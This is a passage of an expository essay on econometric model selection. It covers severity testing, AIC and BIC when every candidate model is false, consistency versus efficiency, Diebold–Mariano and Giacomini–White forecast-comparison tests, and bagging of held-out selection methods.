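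Glymour objects in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* that severity doesn't improve as the sample grows if the true average is exactly $\mu_1$. The severity of the claim that the average is above $\mu_1$ is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 at every sample size. A researcher who requires a severity of 0.95 will therefore accept this false claim 5% of the time, unless she raises her standard as the sample grows. If the average is even slightly above $\mu_1$, the severity eventually goes to 1, as it should, and if it is slightly below, the severity goes to 0. People who think that exact values never occur have little reason to worry about Glymour's case, though an average very close to $\mu_1$ will cause the same trouble until the sample is very large.

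Hoover (2012), in *The Role of Hypothesis Testing in the Molding of Econometric Models*, uses severity to defend economists against the charge that they confuse statistical significance with importance. He thinks that tests are most useful for working out what form a model should take, and borrows an example from Søren Johansen. The data are 100 observations from

$$x_t=1+0.9x_{t-1}+e_t,$$

where the shocks are normal with variance 1, so the long-run average is 10. An economist who treats the observations as independent estimates an average of 9.14, give or take 0.45, and wrongly rejects 10. If she allows each value to depend on the last, she estimates 9.12, give or take 2.25, which is consistent with 10.

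Testing the null that neighbouring values are unrelated is useful in this example, even if no economist would expect it to hold exactly. The estimated coefficient on the previous value is 0.923, with a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the claim that the true coefficient is above 0.8 also passes with high severity. Dependence that strong makes the first interval far too narrow, whereas a coefficient of 0.02 would have left it almost right.

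Hoover also defends using tests to search through many models. He describes simulations he ran with Stephen Perez, based on 36 variables for 107 countries. They generated artificial growth rates from equations with 0, 3, 7 or 14 of the variables, and a computer program then tried to recover each equation. It started with all the candidates and removed insignificant ones along several paths, checking at each step that the smaller model still passed a set of tests. The program kept irrelevant variables at most slightly more often than the 5% significance level implied. It found the relevant ones nearly as often as an economist who already knew the right equation and only had to test its coefficients.

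This is good evidence against the view that any search through the data must produce spurious results. But the true equation was always a special case of the one the program started with, and every irrelevant variable had a coefficient of exactly zero. The simulations therefore don't show how the program would do if all the coefficients were non-zero and many were tiny, or if the right equation weren't available. Hoover explains the program's success by White's theorem that a set of tests will eventually pick out the correct specification if the significance level falls as the sample grows. If none of the specifications is correct, tests that can detect their faults will eventually reject them all.

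An economist can avoid that result by testing a weaker claim. Mayo (2018), in *Tour IV More Auditing*, suggests testing the hypothesis that a proposed solution is adequate for a particular problem. In the moving-average example, a forecaster might call an AR(2) adequate if it loses no more than 5% of forecast accuracy. The AR(2) meets that standard when $\theta=0.5$ but not when $\theta=0.9$.

### Nulls that may be almost exactly true

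A test can reject a very good model because of how the data were recorded. Lindsay and Liu tested whether the heights of 2,603 women, measured in centimetres to one decimal place, were normally distributed, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test didn't reject normality. When they rounded the heights to whole centimetres, the p-value fell to 0.000.

In economics, the efficient markets hypothesis is plausibly nearly true, because traders who find a pattern in returns will exploit it and so tend to remove it. The hypothesis implies that nobody can use public information to predict returns, after allowing for risk and trading costs. Granger and colleagues point out that there is far too much public information to test every variable, so economists can only accumulate results from different variables, markets and periods. A stricter significance level will prevent many false discoveries if most of the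 variables they try don't predict returns, but if most have small effects, it will mainly make economists miss more of those effects.

A small effect can matter here. Suppose a variable predicts daily returns with a standardised effect of 0.02, and returns otherwise average zero. A trader whose position each day is proportional to the variable makes an average daily profit of 0.02 standard deviations. Over a year of 252 trading days, the average profit is $0.02\times\sqrt{252}\approx0.32$ standard deviations of annual profit, before costs, which could be worth having. But a 5% test on ten years of daily data has only a 17% chance of detecting the effect. A 50% chance would require about 38 years of data, and the relation might well change in that time.

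## Choosing by penalised fit: AIC and BIC when every candidate is false

Granger and colleagues would replace tests with a criterion calculated for every candidate, and the two that economists use most are AIC and BIC. For a candidate with $k$ parameters, $n$ observations and maximised likelihood $\hat L$,

$$AIC=-2\log\hat L+2k,\qquad BIC=-2\log\hat L+k\log n.$$

The economist picks the candidate with the lowest AIC or BIC. Hirotugu Akaike proposed AIC in the early 1970s, and Gideon Schwarz proposed BIC in 1978. Their formulas differ only in the penalty, but AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data, while BIC approximates how probable the model is.

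### Why AIC adds two per parameter

A model fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits new data. In a regression with $k$ coefficients, the average squared residual is about $\sigma_k^2(1-k/n)$, because least squares partly fits the noise. The average squared forecast error is about $\sigma_k^2(1+k/n)$.

With 200 observations from the moving average with coefficient 0.5, the AR(3) has an average squared residual of 0.988 and a squared forecast error of 1.018. For the AR(5), the figures are 0.975 and 1.025, so it fits the sample better but forecasts worse.

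To turn the first figure into an estimate of the second, multiply it by

$$\frac{1+k/n}{1-k/n}\approx1+\frac{2k}{n}.$$

With normal errors, $-2\log\hat L$ is $n$ times the log of the average squared residual, plus a constant. Multiplying that average by $1+2k/n$ therefore adds about $2k$, which is AIC's penalty. Half of the penalty corrects for measuring fit on the same data used to estimate the coefficients, and the other half accounts for the prediction error that estimating them adds.

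The same reasoning works for other likelihoods. On average, the estimate's log-likelihood is $k/2$ higher than the pseudo-true value's on the original data and $k/2$ lower on new data. These differences add up to $k$, or $2k$ when the log-likelihood is doubled, as it is in AIC.

The gap is $k$ only if the model is true or nearly true. In *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Misspecified Models*, Basu, Feng and Lv (2014) replace $k$ with the trace of $Q^{-1}\Omega$ (the sum of its diagonal elements), using the two matrices from the sandwich formula. Suppose a regression fixes the error variance at 1 when it is really 4. Each coefficient then adds 4 to the gap instead of 1, so the right penalty is 8 per coefficient instead of AIC's 2, and AIC will choose models that are too large. In one of their simulations, they fitted straight lines to a curved relation involving five variables, with 100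 observations and 200 candidate variables. AIC and BIC tended to select more than five variables.

### Why BIC adds the log of the sample size

A Bayesian compares models by their marginal likelihoods. A model's marginal likelihood is its likelihood averaged over the prior distribution $\pi$ of its parameters. In a large sample, only parameter values within roughly $1/\sqrt n$ of the estimate fit the data well. Each parameter therefore multiplies the average by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt n$:

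$$\int L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\hat L\;\pi(\hat\theta)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{k/2}|Q|^{-1/2}.$$

(The $\pi$ in the fraction is the constant 3.14....) Taking logs and multiplying by −2 gives $-2\log\hat L+k\log n$, plus terms that don't grow with $n$. BIC drops those terms, including the one that depends on the prior.

If two models have equal prior probabilities, the odds between them are therefore roughly $e^{d/2}$, where $d$ is the difference in BIC. In the earlier example with a t-value of 1.96 from 100,000 observations, this gives odds of 46 to 1 in favour of the null, which matches the full calculation with that prior.

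### The tests they imply

Adding one parameter reduces $-2\log\hat L$ by about the square of its t-value. AIC therefore includes the parameter if $t^2>2$, and BIC includes it if $t^2>\log n$.

| Observations | AIC: critical t-value | AIC: implied level | BIC: critical t-value | BIC: implied level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.41 | 16% | 1.98 | 4.8% |
| 200 | 1.41 | 16% | 2.30 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 16% | 2.63 | 0.9% |
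| 10,000 | 1.41 | 16% | 3.03 | 0.2% |

BIC is as strict as the conventional 5% test at about 47 observations and, like the rules of Lehmann and Good, requires stronger evidence as the sample grows.

### What they choose in the autoregressive example

The average value of each criterion for the autoregressions fitted to the moving average follows from the error variances given earlier. Apart from a constant, AIC averages about $n\log\sigma_k^2+k$ and BIC averages about $n\log\sigma_k^2+k(\log n-1)$. Both formulas subtract $k$ from the usual penalty, which is $2k$ for AIC and $k\log n$ for BIC, because the fit within the sample is too good by about $k$ on average. With 200 observations, the average AIC is 4.4 for the AR(2), 3.6 for the AR(3) and 4.1 for the AR(4), while the average BIC is 11.0, 13.5 and 17.3.

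For each criterion, the table shows the order with the lowest average value. The fifth column gives the increase in squared forecast error from using BIC's order instead of the best one. The last column gives the same increase after subtracting the noise of 1, which no model can reduce.

| Observations | Best order | AIC | BIC | Cost of BIC's order | Cost after subtracting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
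| 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 36% |
| 200 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.05% | 76% |

BIC always chooses too small an order, as Hansen says it tends to when the true process isn't among the candidates. But this raises the forecast error only slightly. With 200 observations, the squared error would be 1.022 rather than 1.018. The increase is larger when the effect of distant lags fades slowly. With a moving-average coefficient of 0.9, it is about 2.5%, 2.8% and 1.4% at the first three sample sizes.

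Individual samples vary a lot around these averages. With 50 observations, AIC ranks the AR(2) above the AR(1) only about half the time, and BIC does so about a quarter of the time. Hansen reports that AIC typically gave the lower squared error for impulse responses in his simulations.

BIC can also forecast better than AIC. With 200 observations and 20 unrelated regressors that have no effect, AIC's mistaken inclusions would add about 5.7% to the squared forecast error and BIC's about 1.5%. The result would be almost the same if the coefficients were tiny rather than exactly zero. So an economist who thinks every coefficient is non-zero needs to know how many are large enough to improve the forecast before she has a reason to prefer AIC.

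### Fixed lists and growing lists

Granger and colleagues prefer BIC even though they regard models as approximations. They define the best model as the true one if it is on the list, and otherwise as the one closest to the data-generating process by a measure like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with ties going to the smaller model. They cite results by Nishii and by Sin and White showing that a criterion selects this model with probability approaching one if its penalty per parameter grows faster than $\log\log n$ but more slowly than $n$. BIC's penalty meets that condition, but AIC's doesn't because it is constant.

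Hansen says selection consistency stops being important once economists accept that their models are approximations. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, also finds consistency less compelling than AIC's selection efficiency, because "the DGP is surely never among the models considered".

Hansen and Diebold use "consistency" to mean selecting the true data-generating process, which is impossible if that process isn't among the candidates. Granger and colleagues use a different definition, which still makes sense when every candidate is false but requires a fixed list of candidates.

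Suppose the list stops at the AR(5), which is the closest of the six candidates to the moving average. As the sample grows, the probability that BIC selects the AR(5) approaches one. The same is true of AIC, because any fixed advantage in closeness eventually outweighs a constant penalty. Based on the average values of the criteria, AIC starts to favour the AR(5) at about 1,800 observations and BIC at about 15,800, or nearly 4,000 years of quarterly data. With 200 observations, the AR(5) isn't the best model for forecasting.

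BIC has the advantage only when candidates are equally close to the truth. If a regressor has a coefficient of exactly zero, the models with and without it tie in this way, and AIC will include the regressor 16% of the time however large the sample. An economist who believes that no coefficient is exactly zero doesn't expect such ties between nested models, so the theorem gives her little reason to prefer BIC.

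In the theory of efficiency, the list of candidates can grow with the sample, so that a forecaster with more data considers more lags. No single model is then best at every sample size. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, simulated a moving average with a coefficient of −0.8 and found that the best autoregressive order kept rising as the sample grew from 100 to 3,000 observations. An efficient criterion has to select a model that predicts about as well as the best candidate at each sample size. AIC does this under suitable conditions, but BIC generally doesn't.

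Ding and colleagues point out that this property is demanding only because the definition subtracts the noise. If the data come from an AR(2), the ratio of a fitted AR(2)'s squared forecast error to a fitted AR(3)'s approaches 1, but it approaches 2/3 if the noise is first subtracted from both errors. Likewise, in the last two columns of the previous table, BIC's disadvantage grows to 76% when the noise is subtracted but shrinks to 0.05% when it is included, as a forecaster would measure it.

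The model's purpose also matters, because the two sides have little to disagree about in forecasting. Granger and colleagues assume that the economist is building a model to test a theory rather than to forecast, and they say that a good criterion for forecasting should identify the best forecasting model.

Economists have finite samples, so neither kind of list describes their situation exactly. Ding and colleagues also simulated an AR(10) process with the true model on the list. The true model forecast best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but smaller models did better with 100 or 500. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, add that theory which assumes a true candidate may still be a good guide in some "practically parametric" settings where every candidate is false. It is useful to ask whether one small model would remain the best across the sample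 sizes an economist might have.

### Why no criterion has both strengths

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved for regression that no selection procedure can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal. A procedure is minimax-rate optimal if its worst expected error over the allowed parameter values stays within a constant multiple of the smallest worst expected error any procedure could achieve.

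The conflict arises even with one regressor. Including it adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the squared forecast error, and leaving it out adds $\tau^2\sigma^2/n$, where $\tau$ is the population t-value. The table gives the average addition, in units of $\sigma^2/n$, when the forecaster uses a criterion to choose between the two.

| Rule | $\tau=0$ | $\tau=1$ | Worst value of $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always include | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
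| AIC, any large $n$ | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| BIC, $n=200$ | 0.15 | 1.23 | 3.16 |
| BIC, $n=1{,}000$ | 0.07 | 1.17 | 3.96 |
| BIC, $n=100{,}000$ | 0.01 | 1.05 | 6.41 |

A consistent rule must eventually stop including worthless regressors, so its critical value has to keep growing. But it will then often leave out a regressor whose $\tau$ is close to the critical value, and the resulting loss, $\tau^2$, grows with the critical value. BIC does worst when the coefficient is between two and a little over three standard errors from zero. For a single regressor and 1,000 observations, the worst-case loss is only 0.4% of the error variance, though such losses add up over many regressors. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) shows that the same conflict occurs when choosing the number of components in a mixture of distributions.

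Statisticians have found several ways around the theorem by changing the requirement. One procedure applies BIC to part of the sample and then to all of it. If the two selected models differ, the best model is probably still growing, so the procedure switches to AIC. Otherwise it keeps BIC's choice. Liu and Yang's *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) shows that a data-driven choice between the criteria can be efficient whether or not the true model is on the list. This doesn't contradict Yang's theorem, because efficiency is judged with the DGP fixed as the sample grows, while the minimax standard is based on the worst DGP at each sample size.

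*Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) finds that a method can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal if the researcher rules out a certain set of parameter values. An economist who expects effects of every size would find that hard to justify. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008), van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij proposed the switch distribution, which lets predictions move from one model to another as data accumulate. *Minimax rates without the fixed sample size assumption* (2020) shows that this method is consistent and is optimal under a slightly weaker standard, which covers the worst sample size as well as the worst parameter and allows errors to shrink at the rate $(\log\log n)/n$ instead of $1/n$. AIC meets this standard but is inconsistent, and BIC does not meet it.

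### When false models are equally close

Hsu, Ing and Tong (2019), in *On Model Selection from a Finite Family of Possibly Misspecified Time Series*, study how to choose from a fixed list of models that may all be false, which is the problem most like an economist's. Their main result splits each model's squared forecast error into its value at the pseudo-true coefficients and an estimation term $L/n$. For one-step forecasts with normal data, $L$ is $k\sigma_k^2$, which gives the factor $1+k/n$ used earlier. For forecasts further ahead, $L$ also depends on how the errors are correlated, so two models with the same number of coefficients can have different estimation errors.

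In one of their simulations, the outcome depends on two independent series:

$$y_{t+1}=z_t+w_t+e_{t+1}.$$

Hsu and colleagues compared two models that forecast $y$ two periods ahead, one from $z$ alone and the other from $w$ alone. They chose the dynamics of $z$ and $w$ so that the two models would be equally close to the DGP. In the most extreme of their four designs, the estimation term is about $3.0/n$ for the first model and $1.1/n$ for the second. AIC and BIC penalise both models equally, so they selected the better one only 46% to 55% of the time.

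Hsu and colleagues' misspecification-resistant information criterion (MRIC) adds $C_n\hat L/n$ to the average squared residual, where $\hat L$ is now an estimate of $L$. The multiplier $C_n$ must grow faster than $\sqrt n$, because chance differences in fit between equally close non-nested models are of order $1/\sqrt n$. With $C_n=n^{0.6}$, MRIC chose the better model in 67% to 96% of samples of 200 and 80% to 100% of samples of 3,000.

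However, the forecasting gain is small. With 200 observations, choosing the better model in the most extreme design reduces the squared forecast error by about 0.3%. The heavy penalty can also worsen forecasts when the models aren't tied. In the moving-average example, $C_n=n^{0.6}$ would select an AR(1) with either 200 or 1,000 observations, raising the squared forecast error over that of the best order by 3.7% and 4.6% respectively. Hsu and colleagues note that a much weaker penalty is enough if the tied models are nested, and they suggest using the data to choose the exponent.

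BIC may also keep choosing the larger of two non-nested models that are equally close to the truth, because its $\log n$ penalty is too small to outweigh the chance difference in their fit. Findley's *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* (1991) shows the opposite failure, with pairs of false regressions in which the larger predicts better but BIC selects the smaller with probability approaching one as the sample grows.

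### Confident posteriors for false models

Box's example of three models showed that a bad model can have a high posterior probability if the others on the list are worse. More data can make this problem worse. In the recession example, where the true rate is 20% and the candidates put it at 10% and 30%, each quarter adds an average of 0.019 to the log odds in favour of the 30% model. Its probability therefore approaches one as the number of quarters grows, even though its forecast is always 10 percentage points too high. Diebold notes that the Bayesian comparison implicitly assumes that one of the models is correct.

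The posterior can also concentrate on one model much too early. If the two models start with equal probabilities, after 200 quarters the closer one has a posterior probability above 0.95 in 53% of possible histories, and the farther one does in 22%. In the same situation, Vuong's test has only a 7% chance of selecting the 30% model as closer. Each quarter counts as strong evidence because the likelihood allows for only two possible recession rates.

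If recessions occurred in 18.6% of quarters, the two models would be equally close to the truth. Their log odds would still tend to move further from zero as the data accumulated, and chance would determine which model they favoured. One model or the other would have a probability above 0.95 in about 70% of histories after 200 quarters, and in about 92% after 3,200.

Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, propose a way to measure this uncertainty. They calculate each model's negative log-likelihood for each observation and treat the results as ordinary data. A model's average estimates its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the DGP, plus a constant shared by all the models. They then use a standard Bayesian analysis of averages to find the probability that one model is closer to the DGP than another.

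Suppose that 40 of the 200 quarters were recessions. The usual posterior probability that the 30% model is true is 0.98. Choi and colleagues' approach gives a probability of about 0.69 that it is the closer of the two models, which describes the evidence much better.

They also let the researcher choose the simplest model whose divergence is within a tolerance of the smallest. To make the tolerance easier to interpret, they express it as a share of the best candidate's improvement over a deliberately uninformative model. In the recession example, the baseline could be a model that always puts the chance at 50%. The 10% model achieves 89% of the 30% model's improvement over that baseline, so an economist who would give up 12% of the improvement for some other advantage could use either.

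Choi and colleagues apply the method to the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, which they model as mixtures of normal distributions. As they used more of the data, AIC, BIC and the usual posterior all favoured more components. With 4,000 galaxies, the posterior favoured between 10 and 25. But eight were enough for a researcher willing to give up 1% of the possible improvement.

For a model with estimated parameters, the method adds only half of AIC's penalty. This half corrects for the model fitting its own estimation sample too well, but it leaves out the accuracy lost by estimating the parameters, because the method compares the models at their pseudo-true values. A forecaster with a short sample would have to add the other half. The method also assumes independent observations. Real recessions tend to last several quarters, so 200 quarters contain less information than 200 independent observations,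 and 0.69 would probably overstate how confident the forecaster should be. Since the constant is unknown, the forecaster also can't learn from the method that both models are 10 points from the truth.

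## Choosing by forecasts on held-out data

AIC and BIC use a model's fit to the whole sample to judge how well it will predict. Many forecasters prefer a more direct check. They pick a past date, forecast what came next using only earlier data, and measure the error. Inoue and Kilian's *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* describes ranking models this way as standard in applied work.

### How the comparison works

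Suppose a forecaster has 200 quarters of data and two candidates, an AR(1) and an AR(2). She estimates both models on the first 100 quarters and uses each to forecast quarter 101. She then adds quarter 101 to the estimation data, re-estimates both models and forecasts quarter 102. She repeats this through quarter 200, which gives her 100 forecast errors for each model. She averages each model's squared errors, picks the model with the lower average, and re-estimates it on all 200 quarters to forecast quarter 201.

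Econometricians call this a pseudo-out-of-sample comparison, because the forecaster already knows the outcomes. In a common variant, she uses a rolling window, which drops the oldest quarter whenever she adds a new one. In another, she estimates each model only once.

Comparing forecasts on held-out data is less realistic when it uses figures that statistical agencies have since revised, because a forecaster in 1990 did not have today's figures. Diebold complains that researchers comparing models rarely use the original figures, though this makes no difference for series that are not revised, such as many financial prices.

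### The Diebold–Mariano test

One candidate will almost always have a lower average error, even if the two are equally good. In an example from Diebold, a survey of forecasters predicted US inflation with a mean squared error of 1.80, compared with 1.92 for a forecast derived from inflation-indexed bonds. That difference may be due to chance.

Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test for this in 1995. Let $e_{1t}$ and $e_{2t}$ be the two forecast errors in period $t$, and let $d_t=e_{1t}^2-e_{2t}^2$ be the difference in their losses. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

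$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\widehat{se}(\bar d)}.$$

If the two forecasts have the same expected loss, DM is approximately standard normal in a large sample.

In the inflation example, $\bar d=-0.12$. Diebold doesn't give a standard error, so suppose there are 100 quarters and $d_t$ has a standard deviation of 1.5. If the differences are independent, the standard error is 0.15 and DM is −0.8, which gives a p-value of 0.42. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 0.19 and the p-value to 0.53. Even with independent differences, a gap this size would need about 600 quarters, or 150 years, to be significant at the 5% level.

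The test requires only that the loss difference have a constant mean and variance, and that its correlation between two periods depend only on how far apart they are. Diebold doubts that this is ever exactly true but thinks it is often a good approximation. If an oil shock surprises both forecasters, both losses jump, but much of the jump cancels in the difference. The test also works for forecasts that don't come from a model, such as surveys and expert judgement.

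### Better model or better forecasts?

Economists soon began using the test to compare models. The null hypothesis can then concern either the models' relative forecast accuracy at their pseudo-true parameter values, as if there were unlimited data for estimation, or their relative accuracy with the estimates the forecaster actually has.

A model that forecasts better than another at their pseudo-true coefficients can forecast worse when the coefficients have to be estimated. For the moving average with coefficient 0.5, the AR(5) forecasts better than the AR(2) at the pseudo-true coefficients, but worse when both are estimated from 50 observations.

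In *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, Costantini and Kunst (2018) simulated data from an ARMA(1,1) process, which combines one autoregressive and one moving-average term. They used many pairs of coefficients and samples of 50 and 100 observations. Over a sizeable region of coefficient values, a false AR(1) model forecast better than an ARMA(1,1) with estimated coefficients, even though an ARMA(1,1) had generated the data. The region was smaller with 100 observations than with 50.

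Stating the null at pseudo-true values also causes a technical problem. If one model is a special case of the other and the extra coefficients are zero, the two models make identical forecasts at those values. The loss difference is then always zero and has zero variance, so the usual argument that DM is normal fails. The same thing happens to two models with different predictors if only the predictors they share are useful. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, fix this by adding a little random noise to the statistic. The noise dominates when the variance is zero and becomes negligible otherwise, so the test can use normal critical values in both cases.

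Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, chose the version with estimated parameters, and designed their tests for models that may be misspecified. They compare what they call forecasting methods, each of which includes the model, the way of estimating it and the stretch of data used. Their null hypothesis is

$$E\left[(y_{t+1}-\hat f_t)^2-(y_{t+1}-\hat g_t)^2\mid\mathcal F_t\right]=0,$$

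where $\hat f_t$ and $\hat g_t$ are the forecasts made with the current estimates and $\mathcal F_t$ is everything known at time $t$. The forecaster can therefore also use the test to see whether current conditions, such as a recession, help to predict which method will do better next time.

Giacomini and White estimate on a window of limited length so that estimation error does not vanish in the large-sample theory. If the window is 60 quarters, the result applies to forecasts from 60 quarters of data, and a forecaster who plans to use all 200 might find that a larger model is then the better choice.

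Their null is also very hard to satisfy. Let $m$ be the best possible forecast given what is known at time $t$. The expected difference in loss is $(\hat f_t-m)^2-(\hat g_t-m)^2$, which is zero only if the two forecasts are the same or $m$ is exactly halfway between them. One of these conditions would have to hold every quarter, even as the estimates change. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, show that the null can't hold when the parameters are estimated on a rolling window. They also find that the Giacomini–White approach can have badly distorted error rates for the weaker, more plausible null that the two methods do equally well on average, and they propose another procedure.

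In the 2003 working version of their paper, Giacomini and White forecast eight US series from monthly data on 146 variables. They included a simplified version of the search program that Hoover and Perez had tested on artificial data, where it did well at finding the right equation. On real data it forecast most series poorly, often worse than a simple autoregression or a random walk. Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls all the coefficients towards preset values instead of dropping some, did best for the four measures of real activity. For the four price indexes, none of the methods was distinguishable from an autoregression.

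### Does holding out data waste it?

Diebold thinks economists should stop using his test to choose between models. He argues that the best procedures for comparing models all use the full sample. If two normal linear regressions are nested and the larger is true, the ordinary F-test is the most powerful test. Bayesians compare marginal likelihoods, which also depend on all the data. AIC and BIC start from the full-sample residuals and correct for overfitting with a penalty. He sees no reason to discard data and estimate the same thing less precisely.

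In the moving average example with 200 quarters of data, the AR(2) forecasts better than the AR(1). By large-sample formulas, AIC ranks the AR(2) higher about 91% of the time, while the comparison that starts forecasting at quarter 101 does so only about 78% of the time.

Diebold adds that a held-out comparison doesn't even protect against data mining. A researcher who dislikes the result can move the split point and try again. Some tests allow for this, but they lose still more power.

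Some of this is open to dispute. The F-test is optimal only if the larger model is true, as Diebold says, so it is a poor guide for an economist who thinks both models are false. The Bayesian example also counts less against held-out data than it seems to, because by the rules of probability

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The right-hand side is a score for forecasting each observation from the earlier ones, so the marginal likelihood is a pseudo-out-of-sample score that starts with the first observation. The usual comparison leaves out the score for the early part of the sample.

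A more practical reason to hold out data is that full-sample criteria aren't always available. AIC needs a likelihood and a count of parameters, and its penalty is right only if the model is nearly true. A forecaster can't use it to compare a shrinkage method with a survey, or a ten-year rolling window with a twenty-year one, but she can always compare their past errors. Giacomini and White make roughly this case, and they also argue that recursive estimation can allow for an economy that keeps changing. But they concede that if the economy is stable and the aim is to test hypotheses about population parameters, it is unclear why anyone should hold out data.

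Giacomini and White also cite Granger's worry that a published model may be the result of a long search. AIC penalizes only the parameters in the models a researcher reports, and doesn't account for the fifty specifications she tried first. Held-out data would help if she hadn't seen them, but economists who model US inflation already know what happened in the 1970s. Only data that arrive after she publishes the model could not have influenced the search.

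Diebold still sees a use for held-out comparisons in studying *when* a model forecasts well. He cites Rapach, Strauss and Zhou, who used such comparisons to argue that stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions. A single criterion computed over the full sample would have averaged the two together.

### Which method finds the best approximating model?

Inoue and Kilian compared the two approaches for a fixed list of models that may all be misspecified, in an economy that doesn't change. Under suitable conditions, an information criterion selects the best approximating model with probability approaching one. The pseudo-out-of-sample method, under standard assumptions, keeps some probability of choosing a model with too many parameters. (If the economy changes and the models ignore it, either method may choose a model that forecasts worse than the best one.)

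The reason is that holding out a fixed share of the sample gives too weak a penalty. Estimating one worthless coefficient from $t$ observations adds about $\sigma^2/t$ to the squared forecast error, where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance. If the first estimation sample has $m$ observations and the full sample has $n$, the total added over the held-out period is about

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1m+\frac1{m+1}+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\right)\approx\sigma^2\log\frac nm.$$

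When $m$ is half of $n$, this is $0.69\sigma^2$ however large the sample. Chance differences in the total loss are about the same size, so the worthless regressor is selected about 21% of the time, compared with 16% for AIC. If $m$ stays at 20 observations, $\log(n/20)$ keeps growing with the sample, much like BIC's penalty, and the probability of this mistake falls to zero. C. Z. Wei proved in 1992 that selecting a model by forecasting almost the whole sample in this way is consistent. Inoue, Rossi and Jin also obtain consistency with rolling windows in *Consistent Model Selection*, provided the window grows at a suitable rate, slower than that of the sample.

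Choosing where to split the data therefore also means choosing how heavily to penalize large models. A late split makes large models more likely to be chosen and leaves fewer forecasts for comparing the candidates. An economist who doubts that any coefficient is exactly zero will care less about consistency and more about how much accuracy each method loses when the coefficients are small.

### What bagging changes

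Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, measured this loss for three methods. In-sample selection applies AIC to all the data. Out-of-sample selection is the method described above, starting halfway through the sample. Split-sample selection applies AIC to the first half and then estimates the chosen model on the second half alone. Few forecasters do this, but it has the advantage of estimating the model on data that were not used to choose it.

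They assumed that each coefficient is so small, relative to the sample size, that no method can reliably determine whether to include it. They showed that the results of out-of-sample and split-sample selection depend partly on noise from which observations happened to fall before or after the split. The full-sample coefficient estimates do not contain this noise.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, removes it. The forecaster draws a new sample of the same size from her data, with replacement, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all. She selects and estimates a model on this sample, repeats the process perhaps a hundred times, and averages the coefficients. A regressor selected in 60 of the 100 samples stays in the forecast with a reduced coefficient, instead of being either kept in full or dropped. This resembles the partial weight she would give the regressor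 if she knew its population t-value $\tau$.

The table gives average losses for a single possible predictor, taken from a supplement by Hirano and Wright. Losses are in units of $\sigma^2/n$, the loss from estimating one coefficient, and are averaged over values of $\tau$ spread evenly across each range.

| Method | $\tau$ from −3 to 3: plain | Bagged | $\tau$ from −6 to 6: plain | Bagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
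| Always include the predictor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In-sample AIC | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Out-of-sample | 1.52 | 0.93 | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Split-sample | 2.08 | 1.16 | 2.43 | 1.40 |

Without bagging, the three selection methods rank as Diebold would expect, with AIC best and split-sample selection worst. Split-sample selection does badly partly because estimating a coefficient from half the data doubles its variance. Out-of-sample selection does worse over the wider range because it sometimes drops a predictor with a large coefficient, which greatly increases the forecast error.

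Bagging helps the held-out methods far more than it helps AIC. Hirano and Wright report that it completely reverses the ranking of the methods for many coefficient values. The averages in the table show a smaller change. Bagged out-of-sample selection comes first only in the narrower range, and split-sample selection remains last in both ranges. With three predictors and the narrower range, the bagged losses are 2.84 for out-of-sample selection, 3.03 for AIC and 3.39 for split-sample selection.

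Split-sample selection does best when most of the predictors are worthless. If there are at least four candidate predictors and only one has a non-zero coefficient, bagged split-sample selection beats AIC, with or without bagging, whatever the size of that coefficient. This result relies on the other coefficients being exactly zero, so an economist who expects every predictor to have a little influence can't count on it.

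In the first row of the table, always including the predictor has an average of 1.00, and only one of the six selection procedures has a lower average in either range. There is little to gain from selection with one predictor. The gains come when there are many weak predictors. In that setting, *Bagging Time Series Models* by Inoue and Kilian also finds in simulations that bagging tends to reduce squared forecast errors by a large amount.

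Hirano and Wright checked their theory on simulated samples of 100 observations and got much the same ranking. They caution that a bagged forecast mixes observations from different dates, so the comparison no longer reproduces what a forecaster could have done with the data available at the time. Diebold (2017) welcomed the paper for identifying why held-out selection is inefficient and for showing that bagging can remove much of the inefficiency.

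### Should a larger model have to win significantly?

Many researchers keep a simple benchmark unless a larger model's average loss is lower by a statistically significant margin. Costantini and Kunst (2011), in *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test*, object that the null of exactly equal accuracy is implausible, since the true process is almost certainly more complicated than either model. Comparing average losses is also already a way to select a model, and it penalizes size even without a test. AIC, for example, has a 16% chance of including a worthless regressor. Also requiring a 5% test would cut that chance to 0.8% if the two decisions were independent. In practice they tend to agree, so the effect is weaker, but it still favours the simple model.

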